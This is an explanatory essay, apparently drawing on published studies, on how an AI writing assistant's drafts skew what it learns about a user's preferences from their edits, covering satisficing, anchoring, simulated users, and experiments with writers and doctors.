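# How an assistant's draft distorts the preferences it learns from a user's edits

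## Learning what a user wants from edits to a draft

A writing assistant is a program that writes text for a person, such as an email from a few notes, a summary of an article or a doctor's record of a visit. Most now run on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. The assistant first writes a *draft*, which the user may rewrite, trim or leave alone. The result is the *final text*. Some assistants compare the draft with the final text to write a better draft next time.

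When a user edits an assistant's draft, some of the final text reflects what the user wants, and some remains only because the assistant wrote it and the user left it in. The final text doesn't show which parts are which. An assistant that treats all of it as evidence of the user's taste can mistake its own errors for the user's preferences and repeat them in the next draft.

### Why developers learn from edits

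A language model has a default writing style, and few people want that style for everything. Users could describe what they want in the prompt, but Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* that most users have no skill in writing prompts and may not be fully aware of their own preferences. Because the draft is usually decent, fixing it by hand is often easier than trying one prompt after another. So people edit the draft, and developers can learn from their edits.

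In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method for adjusting a language model to human judgements, developers pay annotators to pick the better of two outputs. Edits avoid this cost because a working product can log them as people use it. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, add that users have a stake in the result, since they will send the email themselves, and infer that the edits should be of reasonable quality. Edits are also more specific than rankings, since a developer can see that a user broke a paragraph into bullet points, rather than only that an annotator preferred one summary to another.

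Having a stake in the text doesn't ensure that users will edit it into what they most want. Someone who needs to send an email has a reason to make it good enough to send, but that may be well short of the email they would have liked most. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may improve a draft only partially, and that the best text may still be far from the one they settle for.

Real edits also reflect things other than taste. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 patient encounters from a product that drafts clinical notes, which clinicians then correct in their ordinary work. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs do not support. The clinician may have seen a recent laboratory result or remembered a conversation that nobody recorded. Such an edit may be correct and still teach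 the model only to make things up. Jeong and colleagues separate these additions from "personal" edits, which reflect one clinician's habits, such as whether to use bullet points or prose, whether to abbreviate terms, and how to order the problems in the note. A personalised assistant is meant to learn from these personal edits.

### One round of PRELUDE

Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a protocol called PRELUDE ("PREference Learning from User's Direct Edits"), and much of the later work on the subject builds on it or challenges it. Its central concept is the *latent preference*, which is what the user wants from a text and which the assistant must infer because it cannot observe it. PRELUDE represents a latent preference as a short description in ordinary words, which can change with the kind of document. The same user might want "bullet points, parallel structure, brief" for an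 encyclopedia page and a chatty tone for an email to a friend. *Preference inference* means estimating the latent preference from what the user writes, edits or chooses.

Round *t* of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The user presents a context xₜ, for instance an article that needs a summary.
2. The assistant infers a preference fₜ from this context and from the record of all earlier rounds, each consisting of a context, a draft and a final text. In the first round the record is empty.
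3. The assistant writes a draft yₜ that follows fₜ.
4. The user edits the draft into a final text y′ₜ, according to the latent preference f⋆ₜ. If the user changes nothing, y′ₜ is simply yₜ.
5. The assistant incurs a cost cₜ = Δ(yₜ, y′ₜ), the edit distance between draft and final text.

The assistant then adds the new draft and final text to the record and begins the next round with an inference that takes them into account. It aims to minimize the total cost c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T over all *T* rounds (200 in the experiments). There is no separate training period, because the assistant learns each time it is used.

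The assistant inserts its description of the user's preference into the language model's prompt, and updates that description while leaving the model unchanged. Gao and colleagues chose this design because adjusting the model's parameters for each of millions of users would be expensive and might invalidate the safety testing done before its release. The user can also read and correct a description in words. CIPHER, their algorithm for the protocol, works this way.

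PRELUDE assumes that the latent preference drives all of the user's edits, and that an assistant that inferred it correctly would reduce the edits to the minimum. Both assumptions allow the final text to depend on the draft too, as it must, since the user starts from yₜ. Later formal work by Misra and colleagues makes this dependence explicit by modeling the user as an unknown probability distribution q(y′ | x, y), the chance of each final text y′ given the context x and the draft y. The same user with the same wishes may therefore produce a different text if given a different draft.

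### What edit distance measures

*Edit distance*, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Turning "The meeting is on Monday" into "The meeting is Tuesday" takes two word edits, deleting "on" and substituting "Tuesday" for "Monday". Gao and colleagues count edits in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes, and use the total as a stand-in for the user's effort.

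Edit distance is a reasonable measure of effort but a rather poor measure of how well a draft suits the user. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) give a small demonstration in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. They had a language model write two haiku about hot dogs from the same prompt, and a single plain sentence from a different prompt. The first haiku was 17 operations from the second but only 16 from the plain sentence. By edit distance, the plain sentence was therefore the closer match to the first haiku, even though a user who had asked for a haiku would consider the second haiku closer.

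People's own judgements of a draft are only loosely related to edit distance. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with human participants, who rated how appropriate each draft was for a given audience and then revised it. Among the 30 people whose data they kept, the correlation between rating and edit distance was −0.32. Drafts with higher ratings tended to be edited less, but much of the variation in edit distance has some other source. An edit distance of zero is the most ambiguous, because a user who changes nothing may be delighted with the draft or may have had more important things to do than edit it.

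The measure also starts from the draft, so anything the user leaves unchanged adds nothing to it, whether or not the user would have written it. A property of the draft that the user leaves unchanged, such as its format or length, is a *retained feature*.

### Simulated users

To test whether an assistant has inferred a user's preference correctly, researchers need to know that preference, but a real person's latent preference is hidden from them as well as from the assistant. Most of the experiments on PRELUDE therefore use a *simulated user*, a language model instructed to hold a given preference and to edit or write as a user would. The researchers write the preference down in advance, withhold it from the assistant, and can later compare it with what the assistant inferred.

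Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 in this role, in two stages. They first gave GPT-4 the draft and the preference and asked it, as a yes-or-no question, whether the draft suited someone with that preference. GPT-4 then revised the draft only if it had answered no. The first stage was necessary because GPT-4 always made edits when simply told to edit, even if the draft already met the preference.

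In this simulation, an assistant that knows the user's preference spares the user most of the editing. Over 200 summaries, an assistant that learned nothing accumulated an average edit distance of 48,269 tokens, while one given the true preference at the start of each round accumulated 6,573.

It is less certain whether the same holds for people. Gröner and Chiou found that GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, wrote in more extreme and more consistent styles than their human participants, which makes a simulated user's preferences easier to infer. Two inference methods beat a baseline without personalisation in their simulation, but they concluded that neither brought a reliable benefit with people. The results of the two experiments clearly differed, but the human sample was small and they had excluded many participants, so the methods' failure with people is not firmly established. Simulated users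 also differed from people in tests outside writing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, a 2026 comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on tasks in which an assistant serves a user over several turns, found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users on retail tasks made assistants look better than they were at moderately difficult problems and worse than they were at hard ones.

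### The hot-dog example

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use a simulated user to show how a draft can influence the final text. In their example, which first appeared in the group's earlier paper *PREDICT* (2024), the task is to summarise an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The user prefers a "style targeted to young children", but the assistant has wrongly inferred a preference for "question answering style".

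The example simply stipulates this error, but it is a believable one. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the simulated user wanted bullet points for encyclopedia pages, and yet the preference that the assistant had inferred by round 19 included a question-and-answer style. (The descriptions they print from rounds 124 and 197 no longer mention it.)

Based on its wrong guess, the assistant writes a draft in four parts, each headed by a question: what a hot dog is, how people typically prepare it, where it originated and where it is most popular. The answers read like an encyclopedia entry. A hot dog is "a dish made of a sausage", its condiments "include" mustard and relish, and it became "an integral part of American cuisine".

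The simulated user judges that the draft does not suit young children, and revises it. The user calls the dish a "yummy snack", replaces "originate" with "come from", changes the working-class street food into a quick and tasty one for busy people, and adds exclamation marks. The revision works as writing for children, but it keeps all four questions in the same order, each with its answer underneath.

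Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues then give the simulated user the same article and the same preference, but no draft to edit. The result is an *independent writing sample*, a text that the user wrote for a task without seeing the assistant's draft. It has the same childlike vocabulary, with a "yummy" food in a "soft bun", but it consists of two plain paragraphs and contains no questions. It is about 90 words long, while the draft is roughly 145 and the edited version 175. The edited version also keeps the draft's facts about sauerkraut, chili and New York, while the independent text has none of these and mentions Chicago.

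The question-and-answer format may have done no harm here. The user asked for a text for children and got one, children's books are full of questions, and the user may be indifferent to format. But a learning method that uses only the edited text has no good way to tell an indifferent user from one who prefers questions and answers. The independent sample shows that the format came from the assistant.

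The hot-dog example is a single illustration, not a measurement, and its "user" was a language model. Language models' output varies from run to run, so some of the differences, including the one involving Chicago, may be due to chance. A measurement would require many articles, repeated runs, human editors, and a count of how often a wrong format survives the edit. Gröner and Chiou think it plausible that drafts influence human editors more strongly than simulated ones, but this example can't show whether that is true.

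The example also stops at the final text. In a working assistant, a learning method would then compare the draft with the final text to estimate the user's preferences. That estimate would shape the next draft, which the user would edit in turn, repeating the loop.

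## Why a draft pulls the editor toward it

Suppose an assistant drafts a 300-word summary of a meeting for a user who would have written 150 words on her own, and she cuts it to 230. She may have wanted it shorter still but run out of time. She may have thought 230 words was about right because it looked short next to 300. Or the draft may have included the reasons for each decision, and reading them convinced her that her colleagues should have them. The final text and the edit distance are the same in all three cases, but the text is better evidence of what she wants in some cases than in others.

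### Stopping when the text is good enough

*Satisficing*, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means stopping at a result that is good enough instead of continuing to the one most preferred. Editors have an obvious reason to do it, since every change takes time. One can write the trade-off down by letting u(y′) stand for how well a final text y′ suits the user, and k for the trouble of making one edit, measured on the same scale. A user who weighs one against the other ends with the text that maximises

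u(y′) − k · Δ(y, y′)

where Δ is the edit distance from the draft y. If editing were free, k would be zero and the draft would drop out of the formula: the user would end with her favourite text whatever the assistant had written. Once k is above zero, a feature of the draft survives whenever removing it would improve the text by less than the edits cost. (Simon's satisficer doesn't calculate this finely and simply stops at the first text that clears some standard, but features survive for much the same reason.)

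In the hot-dog example, replacing "originate" with "come from" takes two word edits, while turning four questions and answers into two plain paragraphs takes dozens. A user with a mild wish for both changes will make the first and skip the second. Satisficing therefore predicts that a draft's format and order will usually outlast its vocabulary. The hot-dog text fits that prediction, but effort can't explain it, because the user was a language model, which doesn't get tired. The instruction to revise may itself have encouraged the model to keep whatever was not plainly wrong.

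When a person satisfices, the final text is fair evidence of what she will accept but a misleading guide to what she would like most. Her changes are the informative part, since each was worth the effort to her. A passage she left alone shows only that changing it wasn't worth the effort. She knows this too, and if asked whether she would have preferred paragraphs had they taken her no effort, she could say yes.

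### Judging from where the draft starts

*Anchoring* is the pull of a starting value or text on a person's later judgement or output. In the best-known demonstration, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that started from 10 and 45 percent in the group that started from 65. The effect occurred even though everyone could see that the number came from a wheel, and payment for accuracy did not reduce it.

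Tversky and Kahneman explained this as insufficient adjustment, in which people begin at the starting value, move in the right direction and stop too soon. People can also produce the starting value themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product, which one group saw written as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other in the reverse order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, both far below the correct answer of 40,320. The students presumably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, so those who began with the large numbers extrapolated from a higher value.

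The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later explained why the adjustment might fall short, mainly for starting points that people supply themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, recognise that this is too early, and move forward only until they reach a plausible year. They therefore stop at the early end of the plausible range rather than in the middle. On this account, anchoring resembles mental satisficing, and an editor with more time or patience should move further from the draft.

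Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed a different mechanism, *selective accessibility*, for starting points that people are given. To decide whether the African share is above or below 65 percent, people consider whether it might be 65, which brings to mind facts that would fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still in mind when they make their estimate. By the same mechanism, an editor who reads a draft about hot dogs as New York street food would think of more facts about New York hot dogs and fewer about Chicago ones. Extra effort alone might not help her much, because she would apply it to material the draft had brought to mind.

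Payment did not reduce anchoring on the wheel of fortune, which fits selective accessibility better than a shortage of effort. The two accounts can both be right for different starting points, and both probably apply to a draft, since the editor reads it first and then adjusts from it. A third possible cause is reluctance to make a change that feels large. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) reports preregistered experiments in which the last digit of participants' phone numbers, used openly as a random number, changed how extreme a given adjustment would seem. If writers share this reluctance, an editor who has already altered a third of a draft may hesitate over the next change because she has already changed so much. The experiments tested only estimates, though, and applying them to drafts is my own extrapolation.

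Whatever its cause, anchoring makes the final text an inaccurate record of what the user would have judged suitable without the draft. Unlike the satisficer, she can't report the gap, because 230 words now seem right to her. Knowing herself well may not protect her much. *What have I just done?*, a series of experiments on people's memory of their own recent actions, found that anchors swayed participants' judgements of themselves as much as their judgements of other people.

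### The anchoring index

To compare the strength of anchoring across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), began with a calibration group, whose members estimated each quantity without any anchor. They then took as anchors the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers, and gave them to other people. The *anchoring index* is the difference between responses to the high and the low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors:

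index = (response to high anchor − response to low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means no pull, and 1 means the responses moved as far apart as the anchors did. For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36.

The same calculation works for the length of a text. In an invented example, if drafts of 100 and 300 words led to final texts averaging 130 and 230 words, the index would be 100/200 = 0.5. The index measures the size of the draft's pull but not its cause. Editors could produce this result because they judged length by the draft, ran out of patience, or were persuaded by the longer draft.

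Measuring a draft's pull requires comparing groups of users, because one user's edit of one draft doesn't show what that user would have done with a different draft. The calibration group in an anchoring study, which makes estimates without seeing an anchor, corresponds here to a sample of what users write without seeing a draft.

### When there was no settled preference

In both satisficing and anchoring, as described so far, the draft obscures a preference the user already had. But she may not have had one. Psychologists use the term *constructed preferences* for cases where people work out what they want while choosing, rather than recalling it.

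The main evidence comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked the most they would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the students had a firm order of preference even though they had little idea how much to pay.

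People rarely price keyboards, so participants might have taken the number as a hint. The next experiments therefore used an unpleasant noise, which 132 participants heard before naming the payment they would need to hear it again. The experimenters first asked some of them whether they would do it for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50. The 10-cent group then demanded about 40 cents on average, and the 50-cent group about 60. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine trials. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, so each person's prices seemed to come from a stable preference.

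Table: anchoring indexes calculated from the published averages (medians for the wheel of fortune).

| Experiment | Low anchor → response | High anchor → response | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune, Tversky and Kahneman | 10% → 25% | 65% → 45% | 0.36 |
| Payment for noise, Ariely and colleagues | 10¢ → 39.8¢ | 50¢ → 59.6¢ | 0.49 |
| Payment for noise, set by auction, Ariely and colleagues | 10¢ → 43¢ | 100¢ → 130¢ | 0.97 |
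| Noise endured to avoid a foul drink, Ariely and colleagues | 60 s → 82 s | 180 s → 162 s | 0.67 |

The auction has the highest index, perhaps because the bidders in each group had all started from the same anchor and could see one another's bids. The plain payment experiment also included people who received no anchor. They asked for about 44 cents, close to what the low-anchor group asked for, so nearly all of the pull came from the high anchor, which a single index doesn't show.

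Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first valuation is largely arbitrary and then becomes a precedent for later ones. They tested this by giving 44 students three different noises, with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents in rising order for some and falling order for the rest. By the last noise, everyone had seen the same three anchors. Students who had started at 90 cents and ended at 10 still asked for 63 cents on average, against 45 for those who had started at 10 and ended at 90. If writing works similarly, an assistant's earliest drafts could shape a user's preferences more than its later ones, and her consistent edits would be weak evidence that she had those preferences before she used the assistant.

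The anchor changed the price participants asked for, but it made no detectable difference when they ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or running out of toothpaste. The trade-off against the drink shows that the effect isn't confined to money, but on the whole participants seem to have learned a narrow rule about what to ask for rather than acquired a new taste. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, a follow-up by the same researchers, goes further and questions whether people reliably know if a familiar experience is pleasant.

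Later results are mixed. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis applied the same manipulation in 2012 and found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. However, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* reports that randomly assigned recommendations changed what people would pay for digital songs, even after allowing for their existing tastes. Anchoring of factual estimates is much better established than anchoring of what people want, and the dramatic keyboard prices are a poor guide to the typical size of the effect.

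When a user has no settled preference, the draft helps create the one that the final text reflects, and a different draft would have helped create another. This is awkward for preference inference, since the user had no earlier preference for the final text to misstate. Whether an assistant should keep serving the new preference depends at least partly on whether it lasts and whether the user would still endorse it after seeing an alternative.

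### When the user learns something

The most benign reason for an editor's final text to stay close to the draft is that the editor learned something from it. Once the reader of the meeting summary had seen the reasons behind each decision, she had good grounds for keeping them. Her final text reflects what she wants now, though not what she wanted an hour earlier, so an assistant that learns to include reasons next time has learned the right thing.

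A field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site, gives some evidence that suggestions can work this way. The experimenters randomised which films the site recommended and asked users what they expected of films they had not yet seen. According to *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, recommendations changed those expectations, reduced uncertainty most for the films users were least sure of, and led users to look for more information. The changed expectations helped explain what users watched.

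An editor can also learn from a draft, because it is somebody's attempt at the right answer, so some movement toward it may be sensible. Any movement toward the number on the wheel of fortune is a mistake, since that number carries no information about Africa. The editor's position is closer to that of the judge who opens the chapter *Anchoring effect*. The evidence in his rape case is mixed, and he has just heard the prosecutor demand 34 months. The prosecutor knows the case but also has an interest in the sentence. How far the judge should move toward 34 depends on how informative the demand is, and a user has the same difficulty with a draft from an assistant that may have guessed her preference wrongly.

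### Ratings pulled toward a displayed prediction

Recommender systems, which predict how much a person will like a film or product, are the closest older parallel to the editing loop. The system shows a predicted rating, the user gives her own rating, and the system uses her rating to make its next predictions.

*Is seeing believing?* (2003) tested whether showing users a predicted rating affects the rating they give. Users of a film recommender re-rated films they had rated before. When they saw no prediction, their new ratings were highly consistent with their original ones. When the system displayed a prediction one point above or below the original rating, their new ratings tended to shift toward it. This happened whether or not the prediction was accurate, although users could also detect a system that manipulated its predictions.

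Those users had to remember films they had seen some time ago, so faulty memory might explain the shift. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled this out by having people rate something they had just watched. In their first experiment, 206 people saw the same episode of a little-known situation comedy. Most saw an invented prediction of how they would rate it, either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5, while a control group of 29 saw none. Some received the prediction before the episode and others after it. The experimenters told some viewers that the prediction came from a system still in early development, to test whether a less credible source would have less influence.

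A second experiment used predictions from a working recommender, which the experimenters raised or lowered. A third used jokes and gave each participant distortions of several sizes. Ratings moved toward the displayed prediction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal article on these experiments, reports that ratings moved in proportion to the distortion over the range tested. The effect also depended on how reliable the system seemed, which suggests that viewers treated the prediction partly as information about the programme, rather than moving toward the number purely by reflex.

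It is odd that the prediction served as information, since the viewers had already seen the programme and were asked how much they liked it. Some may have doubted their own reaction and deferred to a system that claimed to know their taste. Others may have enjoyed the episode more because they expected to, at least if they saw the prediction before watching. In either case, the rating is worse evidence of what they would have thought on their own.

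Adomavicius and colleagues also point out that a recommender appears more accurate than it is if its predictions pull users' ratings toward them, because developers measure accuracy by comparing the predictions with the ratings that users give afterwards. Edit distance has the same weakness, because a draft that pulls the final text toward itself reduces the measured distance between them.

### From single numbers to whole texts

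A rating or a price is a single number, and a draft has a length, a format, a tone, an order and a set of facts all at once. Length carries over easily, as the index above shows. Format is harder, since a text can't move 40 percent of the way from questions and answers to prose in any obvious sense. One can still count. If a draft with the format scores 1 and a draft without it scores 0, the denominator of the anchoring index is 1, and the index becomes

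index = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of final texts with the format when the draft had it, and p₀ the share when the draft did not. If 60 of 100 users kept questions and answers from a draft, and only 5 of 100 introduced them into a draft without any, the index would be 0.55. Each feature gets its own index in this way, and there is no reason to expect the values to agree.

Correcting one feature of a draft can also leave the editor with less attention for the others. Someone who has spent five minutes correcting the tone may have no patience left for the format, and so leave its errors in place. The experiments with single numbers have no equivalent of this effect.

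Another, more basic difference between editing and estimation is that a user who does nothing to a draft already has a final text, while a participant who has seen the wheel of fortune must still produce a number, and a viewer who has seen a prediction must still choose a rating. For that reason alone, a draft could well have a stronger pull than a number.

Ariely and colleagues suggest, however, that people have a range of acceptable prices, and that an arbitrary influence matters mainly when the proposed price falls inside it. Likewise, a user who can't stand bullet points will delete them wherever she finds them. The draft should have most influence on features she is nearly indifferent to. It may therefore do her little harm in any one text but distort preference inference more, because the assistant may record something she barely noticed as a firm preference.

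Anchoring experiments usually ask people to compare something with the anchor before they give an estimate. A user makes a similar comparison when she reads a draft to see whether it is good enough before editing it. Gröner and Chiou's participants did this when they rated each draft. The similarity makes anchoring in text plausible, but experiments in which people edit or write actual prose are needed to measure how large the effect is and how it differs between a draft's wording and its format.

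## What people do with machine-written drafts

Gröner and Chiou tried two inference methods on people, and neither brought a reliable benefit. What the participants did with their drafts helps explain why.

### Learning from people who mostly delete

Each participant edited ten GPT-4o summaries of Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as Hans Zimmer and a 300-page iPhone bill, to suit an assigned audience. The audience was either young children watching an educational television programme or managers who get hundreds of memos a day. For the baseline group, the assistant wrote plain summaries and ignored all earlier edits. For the examples group, its prompt included the participant's last five drafts and final texts. For the list group, it kept a written list of inferred preferences and updated the list after every edit, roughly as CIPHER does.

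If the assistant was learning, its drafts should have needed less revision in later rounds. Gröner and Chiou tracked this mainly with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. From the first round to the last, drafts and final texts grew no more similar in the baseline group or the examples group. They did in the list group, but it had only eight members, all of whom appeared to have cut sentences with little or no rephrasing. The list version also took longer to load, and Gröner and Chiou suspect that the more invested participants had given up on it, leaving those who wanted to be finished. For these reasons, they did not attribute the list group's result to the algorithm.

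Editors who satisfice should change a draft's vocabulary before its structure. These participants did nearly the reverse, deleting whole sentences and leaving the wording of the others alone. Edit distance is probably a poor measure of their effort, because deleting a thirty-token sentence counts as thirty edits but takes one drag of the mouse, while replacing "enterprise" with a word a child would know counts as one edit and takes some thought.

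A user who only deletes text shows the assistant what to leave out, but almost nothing about how she would have phrased the rest. The assistant failed to learn even that people wanted shorter texts. It correctly noted that one user had "shortened the summary significantly", but it didn't note the length of the draft or the final text, and its later drafts were no shorter.

One participant had to turn a summary of NotebookLM, a research tool from Google, into something exciting and fun to listen to for the children's programme. The participant trimmed the draft to two sentences, which still called the tool "AI-driven" and mentioned PDFs. From this the assistant inferred a preference for "a straightforward and factual tone" and for a lack of imagery. But the draft was already factual and free of imagery, and the assistant had been prompted to draw conclusions from what the user left unchanged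 as well as from what they changed. The assistant made the same mistake as in the hot-dog example, this time with a real person's edit.

Across all the texts for children, people's final versions averaged 87.6 tokens and the simulated users' averaged 157.3. People's versions were also harder to read, scoring 63.6 on a standard readability formula against 76.8 for the simulated users (higher is easier). So the simulated users did more of what the brief asked for, while people mostly made the text shorter. Nobody in the experiment wrote for children without a draft, so there is no way to tell whether people wanted texts this short or just stopped cutting at that length. Gröner and Chiou had also told people not to take too long over each summary.

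These results exclude many of the people recruited. Of the 76 recruits, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou dropped 18 for taking less than five minutes, too little time to read the instructions and all ten summaries, and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. They reasoned that the assistant had learned nothing by the first round, so its draft must have needed work. This reasoning is fair for the children's programme but weaker for the managers, because participants rated the drafts about 22 points out of 100 more suitable for managers, and a manager's summary may well have been fine without edits.

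Those 16 made up just over a third of the 46 people who had taken a plausible amount of time. When people leave a draft alone, it completely determines the final text, so removing them makes the remaining sample look more active than a real assistant's users would be. Gröner and Chiou reran the analysis with the 16 restored, and again only the list group improved.

The experiment is good evidence that participants made little effort, but weaker evidence about their preferences, because they wrote for an audience the experimenters had chosen and rated each draft against that brief rather than their own taste.

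### Choosing between one's own text and the machine's

For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) collected text that each participant wrote without an AI draft. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions from a pool of 100, such as whether the country should mandate COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposition, the writer first rated their agreement from 0 to 100, then listed reasons as bullet points, then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT (mid-2025 versions) then produced a paragraph on the same proposition from the writer's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writer to edit this paragraph until it reflected the writer's opinion.

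Writers edited the machine-written paragraph 23% of the time. Most edits were tiny, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited paragraphs, where 1 means identical. Röttger and colleagues had planned to analyse edit distance but switched to whether writers made any edit, because edits were much rarer and smaller than they had expected.

The writers then chose which paragraph they would use to explain their opinion to someone. They preferred the machine's in 63.0% of 4,503 cases and their own in 15.7%, and had no preference in the rest. Picking either paragraph took one click, so low effort can't easily explain this choice, though it can explain why they left the machine's paragraph unedited. When asked why they preferred the machine's paragraph, about half said it reflected their opinion better than their own did.

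That result casts doubt on treating an independent writing sample as the true record of what a user wants. The draft doesn't influence the sample, but the user's skill and patience limit it. Someone who struggles to put an opinion into words may still recognise a good statement of it. However, everyone saw the machine's paragraph last, and asking people to edit a text until it says what they think may encourage them to feel that it does.

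The machine's paragraphs also changed how the writers came across in ways they said they didn't want. A separate group of 10,017 readers, who didn't know who or what had written each text, rated both versions. On a 100-point scale, they judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident when reading the machine's version, even with the writers' edits. When asked how acceptable it would be for an assistant to make their views seem more extreme, the writers gave an average of 35 out of 100. The machine's paragraphs also made them seem clearer and better informed, which they would have been happy with.

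The writers may not have noticed the difference in tone, or they may have accepted it for the sake of clarity. To find out, Röttger and colleagues ran a second study with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a warning before editing, such as one saying that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. That seems a little hasty, because a writer can know that AI tends to exaggerate and still fail to see where it has done so in a given paragraph.

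The machine's version may also sometimes have been the more accurate one. The readers' scores compare it with the writer's own paragraph, and people who write a hundred words for a survey may well sound milder than they are. Either way, writers in the study edited little and preferred the machine's text. But they were choosing between two complete paragraphs, so their choice doesn't show that they wanted every feature of the one they picked.

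### Doctors answering patients

Surgeons answering medical questions have more at stake than people writing about politics for a survey. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) worked with nine practising eye surgeons at an Indian hospital group, who answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. The surgeons wrote some answers from scratch, edited GPT-4o's drafts of others, and for the rest told the model what to change. Each question received one answer by each method, each from a different doctor, so the lengths of the answers are directly comparable.

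The doctors' answers averaged 89.6 characters, about one short sentence, when they wrote from scratch, and 335.1 when they started from a draft. They edited only 34 of the 144 drafts in this condition, nearly the same proportion as Röttger and colleagues found among their writers. Their edits usually shortened the text, and the average length of the edited drafts fell from 355.7 characters to 264.1, still about three times as long as an unaided answer.

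In group discussions afterwards, the doctors complained that the drafts were too long. One said that he would just answer "no" if a patient asked whether swimming was allowed after surgery. The doctors could state this preference, but their final texts went against it, and an assistant learning from their edits would have had 110 untouched drafts as evidence that the length was fine.

The unaided answers don't reliably show the length the doctors preferred either. The doctors found typing from scratch cumbersome, and one worried about forgetting something. Other doctors, who didn't know how each answer was written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. The effort of writing probably made the unaided answers shorter than the doctors would have liked, and the effort of editing probably left the edited ones longer.

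Saving time was one good reason for doctors to leave a draft alone. They took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds on average when they had a draft. But when they edited the draft, they took 50 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they read and passed on unchanged. Three doctors did a session on their phones, where they had to hold down the backspace key and wait to delete a long passage.

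One doctor left in a draft's advice that patients could wash their hair after one week, although he would have said two, because it was "not completely wrong". This is a clear case of satisficing, since he noticed that the medical advice differed from what he preferred and still let it stand. Another doctor said that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking". That would be shifted judgement, but Sharma and colleagues did not test for it, and a remark in a group discussion is weak evidence.

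Doctors in ordinary practice seem to behave differently from those in the eye-surgery experiment. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models drafted replies to patients. In pilots with real patients, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. The experiment's questions were general enough that a leaflet might answer them, while a patient writing to her own doctor asks about her own condition, and the draft may lack what the doctor knows about it. A clinician can also ignore the draft, whereas the experiment's doctors had to delete it first.

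*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) includes a few such replies. The model drafted a 103-word reply to a patient with knee and elbow pain, mentioning possible X-rays, physical therapy and where to find test results. The physician sent 59 words. In another case, the physician added details about the patient to the draft's second paragraph but kept the first word for word, so even a heavily edited reply can contain an opening that nobody chose.

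Clinicians' low use of drafts in the pilots shows that a draft has limited influence on a writer who knows more than the assistant. The review lists edit distance and message length as the common measures, but neither can show whether clinicians got the reply they would have preferred.

### Whether it matters that a machine wrote the draft

People may edit a machine's draft lightly because they edit any text lightly, whoever wrote it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reanalysed essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student revised their own first version after an expert had commented on it, and the revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Language models revising the same essays with the same comments cut the pronouns by 40 to 60%.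 The students' light edits suggest that some of what looks like deference to a machine is just how people revise, though light edits are less surprising here because a student's own first version is much closer to what the student wants than a stranger's would be.

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) directly compared how authors edit scientific abstracts written by people and by AI, and found that they edited the AI-written ones substantially less. The difference came mainly from the text, such as its readability, rather than from what the authors believed about AI. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written ones. Authors with doctorates, by contrast, edited the AI-written abstracts more, perhaps because experience had taught them to recognize patterns in AI writing.

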